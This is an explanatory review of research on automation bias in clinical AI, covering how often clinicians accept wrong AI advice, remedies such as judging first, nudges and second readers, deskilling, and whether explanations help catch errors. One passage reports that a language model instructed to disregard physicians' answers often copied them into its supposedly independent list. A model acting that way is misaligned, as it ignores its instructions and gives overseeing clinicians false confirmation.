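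The opposite of automation bias is under-reliance, which means rejecting the system's advice when it is right. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, discusses both and calls under-reliance "algorithmic aversion". A hospital that tries to reduce one can easily increase the other.

### Why a reliable system weakens checking

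Doctors learn from experience whether checking is worth the effort. In the screening example, 855 of the 860 results without an alarm are right. A doctor who carefully rechecks 100 of them will probably find no errors. She may reasonably conclude that she has wasted several hours. The more accurate the model, the more often doctors will have this experience.

*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes automation complacency. People are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once or when they are near the end of a shift. Automation bias is reportedly strongest when the system classifies a case as normal. The paper adds that a usually reliable model may estimate a low risk of cancer with full confidence even for a patient unlike those in its training data, and a busy doctor has little reason to question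 that estimate.

The absence of an alarm justifies some reassurance. In the screening example, 5% of all patients have the disease, but only 5 of the 860 without an alarm do, or about 0.6%. A doctor is right to worry less about these patients. She would be mistaken, though, to apply the 0.6% to someone for whom the model works badly, such as the woman with sepsis whose beta-blocker had slowed her heart.

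Better models can therefore do less good than their accuracy suggests. The number of a model's errors that reach patients is:

errors that get through = wrong outputs × share of wrong outputs that doctors accept

A hospital can't assume that halving a model's errors will halve the harm, because doctors may check a more accurate model less carefully. Suppose doctors accept 40 of the 100 wrong outputs in the example. If a new version makes only 50 errors, but doctors trust it so much that they accept 90% of them, 45 get through. Checking would have to decline a lot to cancel out such a large improvement, and in most cases a better model will still be safer.

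### How researchers measure it

An experiment on automation bias needs cases in which the system is wrong. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of emergency physicians looking for collapsed lungs on X-rays, used only cases in which the AI was right, so a doctor who copied every answer would have gotten a perfect score. The paper acknowledges that its results can't be used to assess automation bias.

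Researchers also need to score the cases with wrong advice separately from those with right advice. The 1,000 patients in the screening example received 100 wrong outputs and 900 right ones. A doctor who accepts 40% of the wrong outputs lets 40 errors through, and one who accepts 20% lets through 20. The second doctor seems twice as safe, but that depends on what she does with the right outputs:

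| What the doctor does | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs rejected | Wrong decisions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Accepts 40% of wrong outputs and all right ones | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Accepts 20% of wrong outputs, rejects 2% of right ones | 20 | 18 | 38 |
| Accepts 20% of wrong outputs, rejects 10% of right ones | 20 | 90 | 110 |
| Rejects 80% of all outputs at random | 20 | 720 | 740 |

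A doctor who rejects one right output in ten makes more errors overall than one who never questions the model. Right outputs are nine times as common as wrong ones, so rejecting a small share of them adds more errors than catching many of the wrong ones removes. These totals count all errors equally, although some do more harm than others. Of the 90 right outputs she rejects, only four or five are true alarms, and the others lead to unnecessary tests for healthy people. Her scepticism might still be worthwhile for a deadly disease with a cheap and harmless follow-up test.

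What the doctor would have decided alone also matters. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 study of radiology residents, counts a response as automation bias if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion. This simple rule includes residents who would have made the same mistake without the AI. A stricter measure counts only negative consultations, in which someone gives the right answer alone, then changes it to a wrong one after seeing wrong advice.

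Even this measure can mislead if researchers divide by the wrong total. In her doctoral thesis, *Automation bias and prescribing decision support*, Goddard (2012) asked 26 British general practitioners to prescribe for 20 simulated patients each, before and after seeing advice that was right 70% of the time. The doctors' accuracy rose from 50.4% to 58.3%. They switched from a right to a wrong prescription in 5.2% of all 520 cases, a figure that is low partly because the total includes the cases where the advice was right.

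But a negative consultation could happen only when the advice was wrong and the doctor had started with the right answer. If the doctors' first answers were equally accurate in every group of cases, about 79 cases met both conditions, and doctors switched to the wrong answer in 27 of them, or about a third. On the same assumption, doctors who started with a wrong answer and received right advice switched to the right answer in somewhat under 40% of cases. These rough figures suggest that doctors were only slightly more likely to switch when the advice was right than when it was wrong. Most of the improvement came from the software being right more often than wrong.

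### Early reviews and the mammography experiment

*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed 74 papers, selected from 13,821 in healthcare and other fields. Most of the research showed that decision support improved performance overall, but the reviewers argued that it often overlooked the new errors such systems introduce. A blog post about the review, also titled *Automation bias* (Nexus of Ethics, Psychology, Morality, Philosophy and Health Care, 2026), gives its best-known figure, that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. This increase is relative, so if doctors working alone got 20 decisions in 100 wrong, they would get about 25 wrong with bad advice.

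Some evidence also comes from ordinary practice, where machines were labelling electrocardiograms decades before deep learning. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary drugs to control the heart rhythm or prevent clots.

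The most dramatic results come from an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023). According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and graded each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They believed the suggestions they saw came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first 10 were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

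A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, tested readers at similar levels of experience on a different task. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries) on 20 scans, once with AI and once without. The table shows how often they rated a scan as unremarkable when the AI had falsely marked an aneurysm.

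| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Scans rated unremarkable, without AI | The same scans, with a false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Even very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. However, the experiment compares wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with no suggestion. Right suggestions probably contributed to the 79.7% accuracy, so the difference of about 60 points overstates the damage done by wrong ones. The suggestions were also wrong in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than a hospital should tolerate in a real product. This might have made the radiologists more suspicious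 than usual, in which case doctors in practice would do worse. The opening run of right suggestions would have made them less suspicious.

The aneurysm study does have a comparison without AI, which showed no effect of false findings on the most experienced readers. But each figure is based on only 30 ratings. Experience helped in both studies, though the size of the benefit differed.

### Physicians trained to use AI

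A language model gives reasons in fluent prose, which could make its mistakes more persuasive than a wrong number on a mammogram. *Augmentation or erosion* calls this concern plausible but found no study that tested it directly. Two randomised trials, from 2025 and 2026, planted errors in a language model's advice to see how doctors would respond.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received the model's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six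 cases.

Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with the original recommendations and 73.3% with the altered ones; after statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. The participants' top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the original recommendations and 76.1% with the altered ones.

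The averages include the three cases in which both groups received good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases where they appeared. Like the mammography experiment, the trial had no group without AI, so part of this difference comes from the help that the first group received. Twenty hours of training did not make physicians immune to wrong advice, but they might have done even worse without it, which the trial could not test because it had no untrained group.

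### Pathologists under time pressure

*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then did so again two weeks later with estimates from an AI. In each round, they had only 10 seconds per image for half of the images. The AI was a real one, accurate on about half of the images and often badly wrong on the others. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for a common kind of DNA test.

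With the AI, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. But in the 560 estimates made with its help, experts switched from the wrong decision at the 25% threshold to the right one in 29 cases, and from right to wrong in 38. The researchers report the 38 as an automation bias rate of about 7%, similar to the 6% to 11% in earlier medical studies. As with the general practitioners, this is a share of all cases, including those in which the AI was right.

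Some of the 38 switches might have happened without the AI. Estimates of the percentage of tumour cells vary a lot, and an expert who wrote 23% one day might well write 27% two weeks later with no advice. The study had no group that repeated the task without AI, so we don't know how many people would have crossed the threshold by chance.

There were 19 harmful switches both with and without time pressure, but their average error was larger under time pressure (27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4). Across all cases, the experts also moved closer to the AI's estimate when they had only 10 seconds. With so few harmful switches, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of time pressure on their number. The study also used a countdown for each image, whereas time pressure in a hospital comes from a backlog of slides.

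In their later analysis, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate. They interpret this as anchoring. But the AI improved accuracy on average, so giving its estimate some weight was sensible. The experts erred in giving it weight on slides where it was badly wrong, and a measure of average influence can't isolate those cases.

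### Physicians who change their minds

Doctors sometimes change their first answers after getting advice from an AI. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 American physicians a video of an actor with chest pain. The patient was a white man for half of the physicians and a Black woman for the other half. The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions, saw or requested advice from GPT-4, and could then change their answers. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among those who saw the white man and from 63% to 80% among those who saw the Black woman.

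The physicians improved most on the question of where to send the patient. At first, only 12% of them chose the right answer, full-dose aspirin and the emergency department. Most chose low-dose aspirin and an urgent stress test within two or three days. GPT-4 recommended the emergency department, and many physicians followed that advice.

This is evidence that physicians are open to advice from AI, as Goh and colleagues say. But the study doesn't show whether they would have resisted bad advice, because its design included none. The researchers note that by May 2024, the same questions sometimes led ChatGPT to recommend the stress test instead. Following that advice would have led a physician with the right answer to make a harmful switch, and the advice would have reassured one who had already chosen the stress test.

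### Experience and training

The evidence on experience is more mixed than the mammography figures suggest. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists who had more experience, or were more confident working alone, relied less on the AI. Those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more. In Goddard's thesis, less experienced doctors changed their prescriptions more often but did not make significantly more harmful switches. They may have accepted more good advice as well as more bad advice.

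PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* cites evidence that familiarity with a technology can make clinicians doubt their own instincts and accept inaccurate information from it. A doctor with long clinical experience may therefore be less alert to a reliable system's errors after ten years of using it than she was in her first month with it.

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Vanderbilt University, JAMIA, 2026) reviews 45 studies. It found that experienced clinicians may gain less from AI than others, but the results were inconsistent. The reviewers want future research to aim for appropriate rather than greater trust, so that clinicians rely on AI only when its advice deserves it. They also warn that explanations can lead clinicians to trust wrong recommendations.

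Some training has worked in aviation. *Check the box!* describes a flight simulator study in which participants did better if researchers had told them about automation bias and encouraged them to verify the system. In another simulator study, people showed less automation bias when they were responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Goddard and colleagues list training and an emphasis on accountability among the measures that can reduce the bias.

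This supports holding clinicians accountable for accepting wrong advice as well as for overriding right advice, provided they have time to check.

### Judging before seeing the advice

One way to stop doctors from accepting advice without thinking is to make them commit to their own answer first. Researchers call such requirements cognitive forcing functions. Karraz and Shahin cite an experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which these requirements significantly reduced over-reliance without a loss of accuracy. However, the participants were members of the public choosing ingredients for healthier meals, not clinicians, and they liked the most effective designs least. Doctors who dislike a design may find ways around it, such as entering any answer just to make the advice appear.

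In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested in 2026 whether 70 American physicians did better consulting an AI before or after giving their own answers. All of them used a version of GPT-4 that compared their reasoning with its own and pointed out disagreements. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other group answered first, using ordinary references, and then consulted the AI. The second group's score rose from 75% to 82% after consulting the AI, while the group that saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. The AI alone scored 87%.

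The 3-point difference between the two orders could have been due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, the group that saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference. Answering before seeing the AI also took longer, 688 seconds per case compared with 631. When the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions, the gap grew from 57 to 92 seconds. For a doctor with 20 such cases a day, 92 seconds each would add about half an hour.

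These figures are better at showing the drawbacks of asking physicians for their own judgement first than the benefits. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, and the AI was usually right, so making physicians more independent of it was likely to lower their scores. A fair test would repeat the comparison with wrong advice. Even in this study, the AI sometimes did harm. Among physicians who answered first, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted it and fell in 12.

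The trial also found that an AI can anchor on a doctor's diagnoses. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. In a sample of these cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The researchers had instructed the model to disregard the physician's answers, but it did not always do so. A physician who sees her own diagnosis repeated may take it for confirmation. Software could avoid this by running the model on the case alone and hiding the result until she has answered, which would take almost none of her time.

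Karraz and Shahin argue that no such requirement can help when a system raises no alarm, because there is no advice to hold back. That is true if doctors must record a judgement only for flagged cases, as in their radiology example. But a hospital could have the radiologist read every image before seeing any result, including "no findings". This would protect the 5 missed patients in the screening example, but lose most of the time the software was supposed to save.

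### Warnings beside the advice

A less demanding approach is to direct doctors' attention to the advice most likely to be wrong. Goddard and colleagues list displaying confidence levels as a possible remedy, along with giving information instead of a recommendation and changing where the advice appears on the screen. Confidence levels help only if they are well calibrated, because otherwise wrong advice can appear with a high confidence level.

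Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this problem by using other models to assess the advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw a nudge, a prompt meant to influence their behaviour without restricting their choices. It showed ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and gave each recommendation an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light. The rating was the average score from three language models of different families.

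Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the effect could be small or large. This is the most direct evidence that something other than explanations can help doctors deal with a language model's errors. The trial can't show whether the general accuracy figure or the coloured light was responsible. The overall score also combines right and wrong recommendations, so it can hide the harm done when a red light beside good advice leads some physicians to reject it.

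The lights are also automated advice, and doctors may learn to follow them without checking. Following them works if the three models catch the first model's mistakes. Errors planted by researchers may be easy for other models to spot, because those models would not have made them. But language models are trained on much of the same text and may share an error about a rare disease. All three would then approve the wrong diagnosis, and the doctor would see a green light. The nudge also requires the hospital to run three extra models for every recommendation, though it takes less of the doctor's time than making a full judgement first.

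The model can also withhold its output when it is uncertain, as Gitau recommends for bone marrow cells. The doctor then has no advice to follow and must examine the case herself. If the model in the screening example abstained on 100 patients and each took the doctor three minutes, she would need five more hours. The hospital would also lose any correct answers the model would have given for those patients.

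### Independent second readers

Hospitals can also have a second doctor check the model's output. If each doctor accepts 40% of the model's wrong outputs and their mistakes are independent, both will accept only 16% of them. In the screening example, 16 errors would get through instead of 40.

Having two doctors check each output doubles the reading time and creates more disputes over correct outputs, which someone has to settle. If each doctor objects to 5% of the 900 correct outputs, at least one of them will object to about 88, compared with 45 for a single doctor.

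The calculation fails if the doctors' mistakes are not independent, which is likely when both have seen the same wrong output. *Check the box!* describes flight simulator studies in which crews were as prone to automation bias as people who decided alone. A second reader should therefore record her opinion before she sees the AI's output or the first reader's opinion.

The AI can also be the second reader. In the study of collapsed lungs, after an alert from the AI, emergency physicians ordered a CT scan for about two-thirds of the subtle cases they had missed on X-rays. They ordered more CT scans overall, mostly for patients who did have a collapsed lung. Extra scans cost money and expose patients to radiation, and the study probably underestimates their number because its AI never raised a false alarm.

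### Loss of skill

All of these remedies assume that the doctor can recognise a wrong output, an ability that may decline if she rarely works without the software. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI to help find polyps in the bowel. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

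The drop would be a large loss of skill for such a short time. But the study compared two periods, not doctors who used AI with doctors who did not, so other changes could explain the result. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including 734 with AI, and doctors may have examined each patient less carefully because they had more work. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than without AI in the first period, which suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed too. The doctors might also have searched less carefully without AI because they were used to its prompts, a change of habit that practice could quickly reverse.

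The study did not cover trainees, who may never acquire the skill. Wrong suggestions also misled them more than other readers in the mammography and aneurysm experiments. Hospitals could have doctors work without AI on some days and record their performance, but patients on those days would lose the software's benefit. Requiring doctors to make a judgement before seeing the AI's advice would give them practice on every case while keeping the AI's help for every patient. Everett and colleagues' one-hour sessions were too short to show whether this would preserve doctors' skill.

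## Whether explanations help clinicians catch the AI's errors

A doctor who forms her own judgement first still has to decide what to do when the AI disagrees with her. Advocates of explainable AI expect explanations to help her decide. If they are right, doctors who see explanations should reject more of the AI's wrong outputs than doctors who see the same outputs without them, and should accept just as many of the right ones. In the screening example, a doctor who sees explanations should accept fewer of the 100 wrong outputs without rejecting more of the 900 right ones.

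An experiment has to count both how often doctors accept the AI's correct advice and how often they reject its wrong advice, because a doctor who merely becomes more trusting or more suspicious is no better at telling good advice from bad.

### Trust and average accuracy

Many favourable studies do not test this prediction. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) reports that dermatologists trusted an AI more, and felt more confident in their own diagnoses, when it explained its answers. This added trust is beneficial only if the answers were reliable. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a gain in accuracy, but the researchers used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so participants had no AI errors to catch.

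Other studies include wrong advice but report only an average over right and wrong advice. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists reached a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 79.9% with an AI's predictions and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but not every dermatologist improved: 34 did better with explanations, 22 did the same and 20 did worse.

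*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a 2026 review, describes a similar experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI's predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and heatmaps. The 0.8-point gain from adding heatmaps could easily be due to chance. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

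People's average score can rise simply because they follow the AI more often, since most of its advice is usually right. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern among 623 people without medical training. Nature Medicine published the study on 4 August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI.

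Each participant decided whether each of 12 photographs of skin showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole, with and without an AI's help. The researchers picked the photographs so that the AI was right on ten and wrong on two. One group saw only the AI's answer and its level of confidence. The other groups saw a heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from a language model. The table gives the change in accuracy with the AI's help, in percentage points.

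| What participants saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The more an explanation helped when the AI was right, the more it hurt when the AI was wrong. Written explanations have the best average only because the AI was right so often:

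overall change = share of right answers × gain − share of wrong answers × loss

For the written explanations, the net gain is 10/12 × 13.4 − 2/12 × 21.1, or about 7.7 points. If the AI had been right less than about 58% of the time and participants had followed it just as readily, those who read the written explanations would have done worse than those who saw only the answer.

In one example, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma. Its written explanation was that one half of the mole did not match the other, which is a standard warning sign. A dermatologist knows that harmless moles can look like this, but most of the participants probably did not. After statistical adjustment, wrong AI answers lowered performance by 4.8 points more when they came with written explanations than when they were given alone, though the size of this extra harm is uncertain (95% confidence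 interval 0.3 to 9.3). The researchers note that their instructions to the language model may have encouraged a confident tone.

### Primary care physicians and the same explanations

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task. The physicians saw 12 photographs of skin conditions, without any medical history, and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. The AI was right about 79% of the time. With its help, the physicians' first diagnosis was right in 33% of cases, up from 11.5%. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed, whichever explanation they saw.

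Columbia DBMI describes this as expertise acting as a firewall, since experienced physicians can compare an explanation with what they already know. But a measure of accuracy can't show whether the physicians resisted the AI's errors or had few correct diagnoses to abandon. If 100 physicians looked at a photograph that the AI gets wrong, on average only 11 or 12 of them would have named the right condition alone. If all the others replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's, accuracy would stay the same.

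To separate expertise from the difficulty of the task, the researchers gave the same photographs to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did. This supports the idea that experience protects people from relying on the AI too much. But part of the evidence is a count of "deferential" participants, those who never gave a right answer when the AI was wrong, and this count can include people who ignored the AI but didn't know the answer. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a three in four chance of missing every one of the two or three cases where the AI was wrong, and so could be counted as deferential. Someone with less knowledge would be even more likely to be counted. The same flaw affects the finding that deferential participants had been less accurate without the AI.

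Zewe's press article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, also goes further than the data when it reports that clinicians did best with the AI's prediction and no explanation. Their accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 points with a language model's explanation, but a difference of that size could easily be chance in groups of about 38 physicians.

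One result favours the written explanations. Physicians who read them had a better sense of when they were right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.08 for physicians without AI. This could be valuable, because a doctor who knows she is unsure can ask a colleague. However, almost all the physicians were usually wrong without AI, so their accuracy varied little, and one would expect a low correlation however well they knew their own limits.

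### Heatmaps from a biased model

The skin study used an AI that made ordinary mistakes. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues instead built models with a known flaw and tested whether heatmaps would help clinicians notice it. Explanations should be most likely to help in a case like this.

The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, each clinician assessed nine patients, and the researchers randomly assigned 226 to see AI predictions with heatmaps and 231 to see predictions without heatmaps.

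The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that clinicians were about 73% accurate without AI. A reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points on its own and by 4.4 points with heatmaps as explanations. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points. One of them rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. Its heatmaps highlighted the bones, which are less dense in old people, rather than the lungs. Clinicians who saw these heatmaps did not regain the lost accuracy.

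This is the strongest evidence against the prediction. The sample is large, participants were randomly assigned to groups, and the same flawed model produced both the wrong advice and the heatmap, as it would in a hospital. The heatmaps also contained a clue that participants could have recognized, since they all knew that pneumonia is a disease of the lungs.

To use the clue, though, the clinician has to know that the colours mark what influenced the model, notice that they lie outside the lungs, and take this as a fault in the model rather than one of the stray patches that heatmaps often contain. To identify the fault, she must also connect pale bones with old age. Jabbour told the university that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

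The experiment may underestimate what clinicians could learn with practice. According to Jabbour and colleagues, each participant saw only six AI predictions. A doctor who used the same model for months might notice that it predicted pneumonia in nearly every patient over 80. But she could notice this without a heatmap, by comparing the predictions with what happened to the patients.

### Heatmaps and mammograms

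The most favourable result comes from a 2026 study by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists, two at each of three levels of experience, read 200 mammograms three times. They worked first alone, then with an AI's recommendations, and finally with recommendations and heatmaps, with at least a month between readings. The researchers had secretly moved 30% of the recommendations up or down by one BI-RADS category.

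When radiologists saw the AI's recommendation before making their own reading, they followed 36.1% of the altered recommendations without heatmaps and 17.8% with them. For the least experienced readers, the share fell from 41.7% to 20.0%. Unlike the studies of trust, this one measures whether explanations help clinicians catch the AI's errors, and the effect is large.

The evidence is weaker than it looks from the percentages. The researchers altered 60 recommendations and showed half of them before the radiologist's own reading, so each pair of radiologists contributed 60 readings to this measure. The fall from 41.7% to 20.0% is a fall from 25 readings to 12, by two people. If one of them had a reason to be more careful in the last round, the figure would change a great deal. The researchers' statistical model also gives a smaller effect than the raw counts, with a 44% reduction in the odds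 of following wrong advice instead of 62%.

The order of the readings is a greater concern, because heatmaps always came last. By then, the radiologists had read every mammogram twice and worked through 200 recommendations from an AI that was wrong at least 30% of the time. They may have forgotten individual images after a month's break, but they could still remember that the AI was unreliable. They might have followed wrong advice less often in the third round even without heatmaps.

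On the unaltered cases, the radiologists' accuracy was 90.1% with the AI and heatmaps, compared with 86.2% when they worked alone. So they were still using the AI's good advice to some extent, which is evidence against a general loss of trust. But only a comparison with the second round, when they had the AI without heatmaps, would show whether the heatmaps led them to reject any correct recommendations.

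The researchers created the errors by changing the recommendations while leaving the model alone, which could also have made the heatmaps unusually helpful. Suppose the model correctly rated a mass as suspicious and the researchers lowered the rating by one category. If they kept the original heatmap, the radiologist saw a bright patch over the mass beside a reassuring recommendation. When a real model misses a cancer, its heatmap may have no bright patch there, so the radiologist would have no contradiction to notice.

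Researchers could settle these doubts by giving half of the radiologists heatmaps in the second round and the other half in the third, and by using errors that the model really made. The study shows that radiologists can become less likely to follow wrong advice, but not that heatmaps are the reason.

### Ten people, ten reactions

Averages can also hide how differently people respond. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate how far along a pregnancy was from an ultrasound image of the fetus's head. Each participant judged 65 images in three stages at least a day apart, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and then with both the estimate and an explanation.

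The explanation compared parts of the image with parts of images from the model's training data. In effect, it showed the sonographer that the fetus looked like others at 30 weeks and marked the similar regions. This is closer than a heatmap alone to how a clinician might reason.

The participants' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate and to 14.3 with the explanation. The second improvement could easily be due to chance. Nicolson and colleagues also measured appropriate reliance. They counted a response as appropriate if the participant moved towards a model estimate that was closer to the truth than her own first estimate, or did not move towards one that was further away. The share of appropriate responses was 65.8% without explanations and 69.2% with them, which is also not a significant difference.

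With so few participants, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. The researchers also used a statistical test meant for separate groups, although the same people took part in every stage. But a test suited to the design gives the same result, because the ten individual changes in error listed in the paper vary so much. The fixed order of the stages should have favoured the explanations, because the participants had had more practice by the third stage, but the gain was small.

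Six participants became more accurate with explanations, by up to 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, by up to 4.6 days. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% of images to 98%. Another wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought" and stopped looking at its estimates, and their error grew by 4.4 days. Age, experience and opinions about AI before the study did not predict who would benefit. Participants who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, but a hospital could learn which clinicians find them helpful only after giving them the explanations.

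None of the ten had training in this task. Sonographers normally measure the head and look up the result on a growth chart, and nobody is an expert at judging age from the picture alone. The model was much better than they were, with an average error of 9.4 days, so when they had explanations they relied on it too little more often than too much. An explanation could have improved their results just by making them trust the model more, without teaching them to spot its errors, but even that did not clearly happen.

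### Reasons from a language model

Heatmaps leave the doctor to work out what a coloured patch means. Language models can put the reasons in words, which should make mistakes easier to find. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) with 101 American radiologists, who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 difficult cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4 output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short argument about each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

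Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were right more often than any other group. Their accuracy was 12.2 percentage points higher than that of the group without AI and 7.2 points higher than that of the group given the plain diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors.

But the model itself was more accurate when it reasoned step by step, getting 16 of the 20 cases right, compared with 15 when it gave a plain diagnosis. A radiologist who copied every answer would have gained five percentage points in accuracy from this alone. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for whether the model was right. It had no significant effect when they compared only cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, but they point out that this comparison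 leaves out the cases in which the format made the most difference.

The clearest test is how often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis. They did so 30.6% of the time when given a plain diagnosis and a faulty explanation, and 30.4% of the time when given step-by-step reasoning, so the reasoning made almost no difference to whether they caught the error. It was more helpful for accepting correct diagnoses, which they did in more than 90% of cases. That is a benefit if other studies confirm it, but the argument for explainability depends on explanations helping clinicians catch errors.

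Radiologists did much worse with the list of five diagnoses, following its first suggestion in 80.0% of the cases where both the suggestion and the explanation were wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suspect that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop considering other diagnoses. The cases may also have been harder. The model's first suggestion was wrong in seven cases in this format, while its diagnosis was wrong in only four with step-by-step reasoning, so the 80.0% and the 30.4% come partly from different patients. Even so, it is worrying that a machine's list may lead doctors to fix on one diagnosis too early, because they routinely use such lists to avoid doing so.

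Another result suggests that many radiologists did not check the AI's step-by-step reasoning closely. When its diagnosis was right, they accepted it in 90.8% of cases if the reasoning was also right, and in 94.0% if the reasoning contained errors. Some will have reached the same diagnosis on their own and had no need to read the reasoning. But anyone using the reasoning to judge the diagnosis should have been less willing to accept it when the reasoning contained errors.

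More recent assistants can search guidelines and use medical calculators, and some show the user the results. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 24-year-old woman with a very fast heartbeat and badly controlled asthma. An ordinary model recommended adenosine, the usual first drug. An assistant with search tools found a guideline that warned against adenosine for patients with asthma, and recommended verapamil instead. A doctor can open that guideline and check the patient's record for asthma, even if the assistant's written steps don't reflect how it reached its answer.

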